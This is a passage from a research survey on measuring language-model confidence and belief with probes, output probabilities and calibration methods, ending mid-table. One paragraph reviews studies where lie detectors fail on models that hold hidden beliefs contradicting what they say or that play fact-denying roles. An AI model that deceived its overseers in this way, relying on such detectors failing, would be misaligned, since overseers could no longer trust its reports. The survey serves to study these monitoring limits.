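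Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend the same formula. In their view, "I am quite sure that X" expresses both agreement with X and a comment by the model on its own state, and only the agreement should count toward its credence. Leaving the comments out lets researchers check whether a model's hedges match its credence, which would be circular if the hedges helped to define the credence.

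That is a good reason to leave hedges out, but a worse problem with the formula is that models give different probabilities to "yes" for questions that mean the same thing, as Keeling and Street point out. The logic problems from Villuri and colleagues show how large such effects can be. With only YES and NO as replies, the formula equals the sigmoid of the margin, so the threshold that best separated valid from invalid conclusions for Qwen3-0.6B corresponds to a credence of 0.95. With four worked examples in the prompt, the average margin corresponded to a credence of only about 0.5. The formula seems to measure a readiness to say yes in addition to any belief.

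These objections cast doubt on whether the scores measure a belief, but much less on whether they predict errors. Someone who always uses the same temperature and wording can check how often answers with a given score are right, and rescale the score if necessary.

### Probes that pass their training test and miss the truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) first assume that models have beliefs and ask whether probes find them. They studied LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta with 60 layers. Following Azaria and Mitchell, they trained probes, which were small neural networks, on the model's hidden states to separate true from false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes did well on scientific facts, a subject they had not been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated facts, such as "The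 earth doesn't orbit the sun." The table gives the share of statements that the probes classified correctly.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so the first set of probes did worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negation only when it was wrong about the original, which is about 18% of the time. The actual probes scored higher, so negation did change their readings, but not reliably in the right direction.

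For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added all the original facts, in their positive form, and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set. Even with this training, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

The second method they tested, from Burns and colleagues, needs no marked examples. It takes a statement x and its negation, and trains a probe to minimise

L = (1 − p(x) − p(not x))² + min(p(x), p(not x))²

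The first term is small when the two readings add up to about 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that distinguished true sentences from false ones would have a low loss, but so would a probe that returned 0.99 for every positive sentence and 0.01 for every negated one, whatever the facts. Its loss would be 0.0001. Most of the probes on LLaMA 30B learned something like this. At the fourth layer from the end, the average reading was 0.990 for positive sentences and 0.012 for negated ones. The loss was 0.003, but the accuracy was 57%. A standard correction, which subtracts each group's average from its hidden states and rescales them, should have removed the information about which sentences contained a negation, but it failed here.

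Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better correction might solve this problem. They object more broadly that readings can be consistent with one another without being about truth. For example, a probe that detects whether most people believe a statement would give a high reading to "Sugar makes children hyperactive" and a low one to "Sugar does not make children hyperactive". Because these readings are confident and add up to about 1, the training would reward them even though they are wrong.

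Labeled examples only partly help a probe learn to detect truth. Researchers can include popular myths in the training set to separate truth from common belief, but they can label only statements they already know to be true or false. A probe that detects "true and easy to verify" would fit those labels as well as one that detects "true".

Later work explains part of the failure on negations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) follows Bürger and colleagues in describing two directions that separate true from false statements. One works for all statements, while the other works for positive statements but is reversed for negated ones. A probe trained only on positive statements cannot tell the two apart. At layer 7, the direction that fails on negations accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for the general direction, but by the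 middle layers the general direction accounts for more. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, so the choice of layer does not explain their result, but the choice of model might. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negations depends more on the model than on the probe.

Newer probes still confuse truth with other properties. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on answers from three models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating right from wrong answers given in the same role. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Every detector that relied on hidden states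 or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

These failures cast doubt on whether the readings measure support or belief, because a reading of 0.9 might instead reflect a claim's popularity or the form of its sentence. They make error prediction worse only on questions where those properties don't match the truth.

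### An answer can become wrong while the model stays the same

Suppose a model correctly names the holder of a world record, and another athlete breaks the record overnight. The next day, the same question produces the same hidden states and the same answer, which is now wrong. Correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and according to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, "the model need not represent" that relation.

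The argument leaves room for prediction. For answers that come from a hidden state h, the best possible reading is

p(h) = P(the answer is right, given h)

A probe trained to predict errors estimates the share of right answers among cases with the same hidden state, in some set of questions. If that share is usually close to 0 or 1, the probe can predict errors very well, even if the model stores no measure of support. But the share depends on the questions and the state of the world as well as on the model. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that a model stores the support for each claim in a form a probe can read than to the use of probes to predict errors.

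Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best baseline on the questions written for *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal*, but they improved predictions of whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer by 7.4 points. This difference fits the argument, since whether the model declines depends on the model itself.

Another model in the same study gave a very different result. The table shows how many points hidden states added on PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of general factual questions.

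| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Training may explain the difference. Llama 3's developers taught it to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. Size does not explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama's tendency to decline questions does not explain it either, since about 83% of its gain remained without the declined questions. Llama's probes also kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when applied to other question sets.

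A model need not represent how likely its answer is to be right, but some models seem to. The 3-point figure is weak evidence against probes in general because it comes from one small model, and the probes read the hidden state before the answer began. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the words of the answer itself.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. When a misleading association from training causes a mistake, the model's internal processing resembles correct recall. A probe should therefore catch an invented date for an obscure battle more easily than the myth about sugar.

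### Belief without an inner representation

On some accounts of belief, a model could have credences even if no part of it represents them. Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Decision theorists similarly work out a person's credences from their choices, without examining the brain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that many accounts require no inner representation of truth. They still recommend looking inside models, because they think a model's behaviour offers too little evidence, and they set four requirements for what researchers find there. A bet reveals a person's credence because the person wants to win, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about them.

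Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offered hypothetical bets anyway. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model made three probability judgements and 13 yes-or-no decisions, including four bets at different odds. The researchers then looked for a single number z between 0 and 1 that could account for all 16 responses to the case. For the decisions, they assumed that

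log-odds of saying yes = a + b × (log-odds of z)

where a and b are fixed for each kind of decision. If a model's responses had no common basis, a value of z worked out from some of them would not predict the rest. For the most capable models, it ranked the remaining responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time. It did much worse for weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra also came close to following the odds it was given, while weaker models often demanded a higher z before they would accept a bet.

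Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough for belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions of interpretationism might also imply that a thermometer has beliefs. It also cites a judgement that most philosophers of mind probably favour representationalism, the view that having a belief means having a suitable inner representation.

The result also adds little support for probes. In the best models, a single stated probability recovered more than 90% of the predictive performance of z, so an observer could get most of the same information by asking the model. Consistency does not make a model right, since it could bet consistently on a false belief.

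The credence may also belong more to one conversation than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A reading from one run may therefore not match the model's confidence in another.

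### Instruments and working parts

A measurement can be useful even if the thing measured has no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, although the snow knows nothing. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can predict prices well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the predictions are not what the uncle believes. The example shows that a probe's probability need not be the model's credence, even if it is accurate.

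A probe that works because certain hidden states have usually accompanied errors may fail when the questions or the model change, because that relationship could change too. Similarly, someone who relies on an uncle's mistakes to forecast prices will get them wrong if the uncle takes a finance course and starts to get prices right.

Evidence that a model acts on a confidence signal counters a different part of the sceptical case. The uncle buys shares based on his own view, not the reversed forecast. Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma 3 27B declined to answer by changing its hidden states. This supports the view that some functional state guides the model's behaviour, whether or not it should be called a belief.

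What that state tracks depends on training. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because its internal states only need to help predict the text, whether or not the text is true. Training on human ratings can reward true answers, and might turn some of these states into beliefs. But Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they think is true. If the raters were parents who believed that sugar makes children hyperactive, the model could learn to be confident in this myth and to act on that confidence. A probe could then measure the confidence perfectly without giving any information about whether clinical trials support the claim.

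## Whether readings track evidence or wording and familiarity

Well-supported claims tend to differ from weakly supported ones in wording and familiarity as well as evidence. Expert panels phrase their conclusions as recommendations, while a report of one small trial is full of measurements and comparisons. Textbooks, newspapers and leaflets repeat established findings far more often than tentative ones. A probe could therefore separate strong claims from weak ones by responding to writing style or a familiar subject, and an ordinary test would not show whether it was responding to these or to the evidence.

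### Grades for medical claims

Medicine suits a stricter test because its panels publish grades of evidence. For *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) collected 45,134 short medical claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 had a grade of high, moderate, low or very low. For example, "Screening for syphilis infection during pregnancy" had a high grade, and "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces" had a very low one.

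The study covered 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including medical and reasoning models. A linear probe for each model learned from 14,425 training claims to predict the grade from the hidden state at the claim's last token. On 3,093 test claims, the probes had a median AUROC of 0.718, averaged over the four tasks of separating one grade from the rest, compared with 0.448 for probes trained on shuffled grades.

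The models did much worse than the probes when asked to state the grade. The probes were right for about 47% of claims. The median model was right for 22.2%, or 21.8% with eight worked examples in the prompt, while random guessing would give 25%. Six models gave no usable grades without examples, because they ignored the format or gave nearly every claim the same grade.

These accuracies make the probes look better than they are. Answering "low" every time would have been right for 48.5% of the test claims (1,501 of them), slightly more than the median probe. Rank correlation with the true grade is a fairer comparison. The median correlation was 0.34 for the probes and −0.03 for the models' stated grades, so only the probes put the claims in a roughly sensible order.

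Two American expert panels, the US Preventive Services Task Force and the Community Preventive Services Task Force, graded only 346 of the 20,611 claims. Another 19,870 came from Trialstreamer, a database that processes trial reports automatically. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by a computed score for risk of bias, then graded the best quarter moderate, the middle half low and the worst quarter very low. A doctor who saw only the sentence about polished surfaces could hardly guess its grade, so the models' failure to state these grades is weak evidence about their ability to judge medical research. The remaining 395 claims describe medical practices that a later trial overturned. The study gave them the grade they seemed to deserve before that trial, which was high by default.

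### Word counts do better than hidden states

A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim had an AUROC of 0.789, higher than the probe's on any of the 22 models. Adding hidden states to this classifier's score did not help for any model and lowered the AUROC by 0.056 on average. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, however, probes at their best layers beat a word-count classifier.

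The drop suggests that the fitting procedure picked up chance patterns in thousands of hidden-state entries, since a well-fitted classifier would ignore inputs that don't help. It does not mean that hidden states contain less information than words. Overfitting might also help explain why the smallest model had the best probe. In the Qwen3 family, the AUROC fell from 0.757 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.704 with 14 billion. Larger models have longer hidden states, which give a probe more weights to fit to the same claims. Tayebi Arasteh suggests instead that small models' hidden states reflect surface features of the text more closely. Under either explanation, the probes were not measuring an ability to judge evidence that improves with model size.

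The probes picked up more than the crudest features of the text. Their AUROC was 0.113 higher than that of a classifier given only a claim's length, its share of hedging words and how common its words are. The best test of whether they also detected something beyond vocabulary would be to compare claims with nearly the same words but different grades, which a word counter cannot separate. The collection contained almost no such pairs. Among the most similar third of its pairs, the word-based score ordered the two claims correctly 8.4 percentage points more often than the probe did.

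The probes' performance also fell sharply when the test claims came from somewhere new.

| Test claims | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same mix of sources as in training | 0.718 |
| Training and test within one source | 0.599 |
| Topics absent from training | 0.580 |
| Grading framework absent from training | 0.520 |

The figure for new topics averages very different results, from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to a perfect 1.000 for cardiovascular disease. According to Tayebi Arasteh, the highest scores came on topics whose claims come from a single source with its own pattern of grades, so recognising the source was enough to score well. For new grading frameworks, the result was no better than with shuffled grades.

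The probes' failure across frameworks is weaker evidence against them because the frameworks grade different things. The Trialstreamer score describes the conduct of one trial, while the panels judge whole bodies of research. The study also converted the grades to a common scale, where it counted both D and I grades from the US Preventive Services Task Force as very low. The Task Force gives a D when it recommends against a service, often on good evidence, and an I when the evidence is insufficient, so even a perfect measure of evidence would have done badly on that part of the test.

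### Evidence grade and truth

A probe for evidence grade might just detect whether a claim is true. In the full collection, the direction in the hidden states that tracked grade also separated true claims from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.842. But source, grade and truth were closely linked in that collection. Nearly all the false high-grade claims were overturned practices, with a median length of 130 words, while most of the true high-grade claims were findings from the Community Preventive Services Task Force, with a median length of 15 words.

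Some of the labels are also doubtful. One entry, on lockable pesticide storage boxes in rural Sri Lanka, is labelled false because the practice failed. But the text accurately reports that the boxes did not reduce poisoning. It ends by calling the result a reversal, so a probe could identify such an entry from its last sentence.

Tayebi Arasteh built a second set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade to separate grade from truth. The low-grade claims came mainly from a collection of trial results, each paired with its opposite. For example, "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo" was true, and the same sentence with "decreases" was false. In this set, the grade direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 0.504, and the directions for grade and truth were at right angles.

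This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. Only the high and low grades had enough claims to include, and their claims came from different sources, which is probably why a probe could tell them apart almost perfectly. The result mainly shows that a direction that identifies a claim's source does not identify whether the claim is true. The one comparison without this problem, between true and false claims of low grade, gave a median AUROC of 0.585 on just 34 claims. Right angles are also to be expected, since almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. The study therefore leaves open whether models represent strength of evidence and truth separately.

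In the six models tested, changing hidden states along the grade direction also affected the certainty the models expressed no more than changing them along a random direction did. The probes still flagged weakly supported claims with a median AUROC of 0.692, but a text classifier did about as well, so a hospital that wanted such a warning would not need access to the model's hidden states.

### Recall and truth

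Familiarity is a harder problem than wording because it can make a model's internal states for a false answer resemble those for a correct one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tests this with 12,293 questions about the parents, spouses and birth dates of named people. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of them correctly.

The researchers sorted the wrong answers by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the question. If this changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error associated, meaning that it drew on something the model had learned about the person. For example, the model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because training data often mentions Obama and Chicago together. The other errors, which they called unassociated, depended much less on who the person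 was. For example, the model might invent a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about.

The table shows how well five signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.84 | 0.62 |
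| Output probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe scored 0.69 even though its training set contained 1,000 associated errors and 1,000 correct answers. It was still the best of the five signals, and the output probability was no better than chance. Hidden states therefore contain some information about these errors that the output probability lacks, but too little to rely on.

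Users are also more likely to meet associated errors when they ask about well-known subjects. The researchers grouped people by how often their Wikipedia pages were viewed. In the least popular group, 5% of answers were correct and 1% were associated errors, compared with 52% and 14% in the most popular group. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular.

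A probe can be well calibrated and still give true and false answers the same score. Suppose a probe could detect perfectly whether a model was drawing on learned associations, but nothing else. For the most popular people, 52 of every 66 answers that draw on such associations are correct, so the probe would be calibrated if it gave all of them 0.79. The false answers would also get 0.79, so users would see a high score next to the falsehoods that the model produces with most confidence. The probe's overall AUROC would still look good, because most errors don't draw on learned associations.

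Training a model to decline also largely fails to separate associated errors from correct answers. After the researchers trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it also declined 28% of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for such questions only to 33%.

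Part of this similarity comes from the sorting method, which selects errors in which the name mattered about as much as it does in correct answers. The researchers therefore also disturbed the hidden states at the name and at the end of the question, and again found that associated errors behaved like correct recall. The questions cover only four facts about people, and the two models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for other questions and models.

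The "known" features that tracing studies found for familiar names would also track familiarity rather than evidence. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that models learn to recognise an entity long before they have reliable facts about it.

### Counting what a model has read

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) proposes a simple check on a familiarity reading. If the reading reflects training exposure, it should rise steadily with the logarithm of a subject's popularity. But page views, a measure of popularity, are only a stand-in for training exposure, so a more direct check needs the training data.

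In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data anyone can search. They wrote four-option questions from passages in that data and counted how often the name of each question's subject appeared in the data. They compared frequent names with names that appeared exactly once. In the table, the classifier is a small network that scores each of the four options from its hidden state and picks the one with the highest score.

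| OLMo 2 model | Model right, frequent names | Model right, single mention | Classifier right, frequent names | Classifier right, single mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.5% | 53.6% | 90.8% | 75.7% |
| 13B | 87.7% | 60.9% | 91.3% | 77.5% |
| 32B | 92.2% | 68.2% | 93.0% | 79.4% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that models store rare facts that they fail to express. Their main comparison is between a "separability" of 84% for rare names and the smallest model's accuracy of 54%, but these numbers measure different things. The 84% is a linear probe's average reading on correct answers, so a probe that returned 0.84 for every answer, right or wrong, would get the same result. The table supports their conclusion better because all its figures are shares of questions answered correctly. In the smallest model, the classifier's advantage is 22 points for rare names and 4 points for frequent names.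 In the largest, it is 11 points and 1 point.

Some of that advantage may come from recognising which options sound plausible. The team also tested the models on events after 25 March 2025, which could not have been in their training data. On one set of questions about these events, the classifier still picked the right option 67% to 75% of the time. General knowledge or clues in the wording must explain much of that accuracy.

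The comparison of seen with unseen content is also limited because the main results include only unseen questions that the models always missed. Ye and colleagues removed every unseen question that any of the three models had answered correctly at least once in 11 open-ended attempts, to exclude questions that older knowledge could answer. An appendix gives the results without this filter. The table shows the linear probe's average reading for correct answers.

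| OLMo 2 model | Seen, web pages | Unseen current events, filtered | Unseen current events, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 13B | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 32B | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Without the filter, the readings for unseen events were about as high as those for seen content, and in the largest model they were higher. Readings for a second set of unseen questions were lower even without the filter, between 0.42 and 0.56, so the result depends heavily on which questions represent unseen knowledge. The models' accuracy was a more consistent indicator, as it was lower on both unfiltered sets than on seen content at every model size.

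Asking the models to check their own answers gave similarly ambiguous results. The largest model correctly judged whether its answers were right 83.8% of the time on seen academic content, but only about 54% of the time on the filtered unseen questions. However, 83.0% of its academic answers were right, so it would have scored almost as well by approving every answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for the share of right answers.

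LUMOS also counts names rather than claims, so a person's name could appear 10,000 times in the data while the fact in question appears once. Exact matching also misses references that use other words. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that the frequency of a specific fact is hard to estimate even with full access to the data.

A count of mentions also doesn't show how many sources are independent. News agencies distribute the same article to many papers, and reporters rewrite press releases. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) contrasts counting mentions with the newsroom rule that a story needs two sources, which counts independent sources and not publications. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which Qwen 2.5 models abandoned correct beliefs much more often as the share of false claims in their further training rose. That experiment did not compare copies with independent reports,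 so it shows that repetition can change models' beliefs but not whether models give copies less weight.

### Familiarity and the stability of beliefs

Familiar material may also disturb a model's judgements less than unfamiliar material does. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 21 open models, using statements that are neither true nor false in the real world. Some came from well-known fiction, such as that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names, such as the city of Norminsk in the country of Jamoates.

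The team put 100 such statements in a prompt, presented as things to believe, and then had the model classify a statement about the real world as true, false or neither. They measured the share of true statements that a model accepted without the added material but no longer accepted with it. For statements about the locations of cities, the median share was 51% to 53% after invented names, 27% after a mixture of fictional statements, and 17% after statements that are true within their fictional worlds. Word definitions showed the same pattern, with 49% to 67% after invented names and 29% to 34% after fiction.

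These results provide little evidence about whether models are less likely to abandon familiar facts, because the experiment varied the familiarity of the surrounding material, not of the facts themselves. A hundred sentences about nonexistent places might also make "neither" seem a more suitable answer. More direct evidence comes from an exploratory analysis of the abandoned facts, in which rare or obscure concepts were a recurring theme for 15 of the 21 models. The team had no access to the training data, so it inferred familiarity from the statements' sources and the models' token probabilities.

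A parallel test with probes found much smaller effects. Dies and colleagues retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements marked as true. In each of the three subjects, fewer than 8% of the true statements that the probe had originally classified as true were reclassified as not true. But retraining a probe doesn't change the model's hidden states. The small effect shows that the probe's boundary between true and untrue was fairly stable, but it doesn't show that the same material in a prompt would have little effect on the model.

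### What researchers have measured

Researchers have measured the chance that a claim is correct more thoroughly than any other meaning of support. Probes predict correctness well when errors come from missing knowledge, but poorly when they come from misleading associations. Rathmayr and colleagues' grounding probes predicted human judgements of whether passages in the prompt supported a response. However, a probe's reading could match those judgements and still not change correctly when the passages change.

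Studies have only partly measured training exposure. LUMOS counted names in the training data of one family of models, and other studies used popularity as a substitute, but none compared a reading with the number of independent sources behind a claim. The evidence grade is the least well measured of the four. The one study that tested it had few expert grades, and using hidden states did not improve its predictions of those grades beyond what the wording of the claims already provided.

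### Separating repetition from independent support

An experiment with invented facts could separate the effects of repetition and independent support. It could build on *The Future of Facts*, which trained models on made-up facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and used several versions of each sentence. Because the names are invented, researchers can control exactly how often a model reads about each fact.

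Suppose a team invents several thousand drugs, decides by coin toss whether each one works, and invents clinics that report on them. Each clinic is right 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the others'. The training text names the clinic behind every report and, for a separate group of drugs, also states whether each one really works, so the model has a chance to learn how reliable clinics are.

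One report that a drug works adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the log-odds, which raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.70. Sixteen articles that repeat this report add nothing more. Agreeing reports from four independent clinics add 3.39 in total, which raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.97. The team could compare four groups of drugs for which all the reports agree.

| Articles | Independent clinics | Probability the evidence justifies |
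|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.97 |

A reading of familiarity would be higher in the second row than in the third, while a reading of support would be higher in the third. To measure the two influences together, the team could fit

log-odds of the reading = a + b × ln(articles) + c × (log-odds the evidence justifies)

If a reading measured support perfectly, a and b would be 0 and c would be 1. If it responded only to repetition, b would be positive and c would be 0.

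To keep the wording from indicating how strongly a claim is supported, the team would reword the repeated articles so that they vary as much as the independent ones. It would also train several copies of the model, assigning the drugs to different groups each time. The same test sentence would then have strong support in one copy and weak support in another, so a classifier given only the sentence could not determine whether its support was strong or weak in a given copy.

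The team should first apply an existing correctness probe without retraining it, to learn what current readings respond to. It could then train a new probe on some of the drugs and test it on the rest. If the new probe succeeded where the old one failed, the hidden states would contain information about independent support that current probes don't use. If both failed, the model might never have stored that information, in which case a better probe would not help. A probe that worked on invented drugs might still fail on facts a model learned from ordinary text, where few articles name their original source so clearly.

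Expert grades need a different test because researchers cannot assign them at random. Panels sometimes grade the same service differently for different groups of patients, which yields pairs of claims with almost the same wording but different grades. Only 122 claims in the clinical study came from the US Preventive Services Task Force, so a useful collection of these pairs would have to draw on many more guidelines.

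## Whether readings change correctly when the evidence changes

A measure of support should go up when someone adds evidence for a claim and down when someone takes it away. Most calibration tests can't show whether a reading does this, because they present each question with one fixed set of material. A probe could do well on such a test by detecting which questions are hard, even if its readings didn't depend on the evidence in the prompt.

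### The balance and the amount of evidence

To judge whether a reading has moved far enough, we need a unit for the weight of evidence, the change in log-odds that a piece of evidence produces. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, set out the idea in his 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. The unit that Good and Turing used is the deciban:

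weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

Suppose a trial report raises the probability that a drug works from 0.5 to 0.8. The odds, p/(1 − p), go from 1 to 4, so the report has a weight of about 6 decibans. If the probability had started at 0.9, the same report would have raised the odds from 9 to 36 and the probability to only 0.97. The probability rises by 0.30 in the first case and 0.07 in the second, but the weight is the same because it depends only on how much more likely the report is if the drug works than if it doesn't, which here is four times. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) recommends the measure partly because it keeps the evidence separate from the base rate. Weights also add up when the evidence is independent given whether the claim is true, as with the reports from independent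 clinics in the invented-drug experiment.

The economist John Maynard Keynes had used "weight" differently in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), to mean the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. A new trial that finds no benefit lowers the probability that a drug works but increases the weight in his sense. The philosopher James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), distinguishes the balance of the evidence (how strongly it favours a claim) from its weight (how much of it there is). In these terms, Good's decibans measure changes in the balance.

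One coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Another has never been tossed and might be biased either way. For both, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5. The probabilities differ only after more evidence comes in. If every possible bias was equally likely at the start, ten heads in a row raise the probability to 0.92 for the untossed coin but only to 0.505 for the coin with 1,000 earlier tosses.

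A single reading of 0.5 can't distinguish a drug with thirty conflicting trials from a drug that nobody has studied. A measure of support would need either a second number for the amount of evidence or a test of how easily new evidence changes the reading. The studies below measure only the balance of evidence for and against a claim.

### Calibration across evidence states

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) gives models the same problem several times with different evidence. The paper calls a question plus its available evidence an evidence state. For each state x, the success rate p(x) is how often a particular model answers correctly, and c(x) is the model's confidence before it answers.

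Their standard, evidence-state calibration, has two requirements. The average success rate across all states with the same confidence must equal that confidence, as in ordinary calibration. In addition, when the evidence for a problem changes, the confidence must change by as much as the success rate does:

c(x₂) − c(x₁) ≈ p(x₂) − p(x₁)

Suppose a model diagnoses patients correctly 20% of the time from the medical history alone and 80% of the time when it also has a blood test. A confidence of 0.5 in both cases is calibrated, because the model is right half the time on average, but it doesn't change when the blood test is added.

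Li and colleagues prove that the squared error for each problem splits into two parts:

average of (c − p)² = (average c − average p)² + ½ × average of δ²

Here δ is the change in confidence minus the change in success rate between two states. The average is over all ordered pairs of states, including each state paired with itself. The table applies the formula to the patient.

| Confidence from history alone | Confidence with blood test | Error in the average | Error in the change | Total |
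|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The confidence in the last row is 0.1 too high in both states, but it changes by the right amount in response to the blood test, so subtracting 0.1 would correct it. Rescaling can't correct a confidence that stays at 0.5.

This standard compares probabilities, whereas Good's measure compares log-odds. Evidence that raises the success rate from 0.98 to 0.998 therefore hardly counts under this standard, although its weight in Good's measure is about 10 decibans. The standard also measures how likely the model is to be right given the prompt, not how well the prompt supports the answer. If a model learned a date in training, removing the paragraph that states it from the prompt may change neither the model's success rate nor its confidence.

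### Training on incomplete evidence

Li and colleagues created evidence states by leaving material out. For patients from hospital records (MIMIC) and cases based on medical exam questions (MedQA), each state adds a different selection of examination findings, images and test results to the patient's history. Questions in the third dataset, MuSiQue, require facts from three paragraphs, and each state contains none, one, two or all three of them. Irrelevant paragraphs fill the remaining places in every state except the question-only one. Without this filler, a reading could succeed by measuring length. In a test by Villuri and colleagues, simple features such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt predicted better than any probe did whether a model would write a correct conclusion.

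The model then answers ten times from each state, and the share of right answers becomes the training target. A copy of the model reads the same state and must reply with A (it has enough information to answer) or S (it should seek more). A softmax over the logits of these two letters gives the probability of A, which is the model's confidence c.

The team trains a small set of added weights, using cross-entropy loss, so that c matches the target. The method, SuffiCE, reads an output probability from the fine-tuned model. It does not use a probe, and the training changes the hidden states that a probe would read.

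The table compares SuffiCE with the untrained output probability after Platt scaling on Qwen3.8-27B. The Brier scores compare confidence with the success rate in each state rather than with single right or wrong answers, so they are lower than those in earlier sections. The change correlation is the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rate as evidence is added to the same problem, so a confidence that rises by the same amount with every addition gets no credit.

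| Dataset | Brier, rescaled | Brier, SuffiCE | AUROC, rescaled | AUROC, SuffiCE | Change correlation, rescaled | Change correlation, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.788 | 0.857 | 0.286 | 0.447 |
| MedQA | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.744 | 0.826 | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| MuSiQue | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.738 | 0.830 | 0.423 | 0.717 |

The largest improvement the team reports is for Qwen3.5-9B on MedQA, where SuffiCE's Brier score was 60% lower than that of the untrained output probability. Platt scaling alone achieved more than four fifths of that reduction. The change correlations are better evidence for the method, because SuffiCE had the highest correlation for all four models on all three datasets, although some of its leads on MedQA were small. Its confidence still often changed by the wrong amount. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average gap between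 the change in confidence and the change in success rate ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Part of this gap is noise from estimating each success rate from only ten answers.

One MedQA case is about a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray shows a blockage that several conditions could cause, and a biopsy settles the diagnosis. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

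| Evidence | Success rate | Untrained confidence | SuffiCE confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
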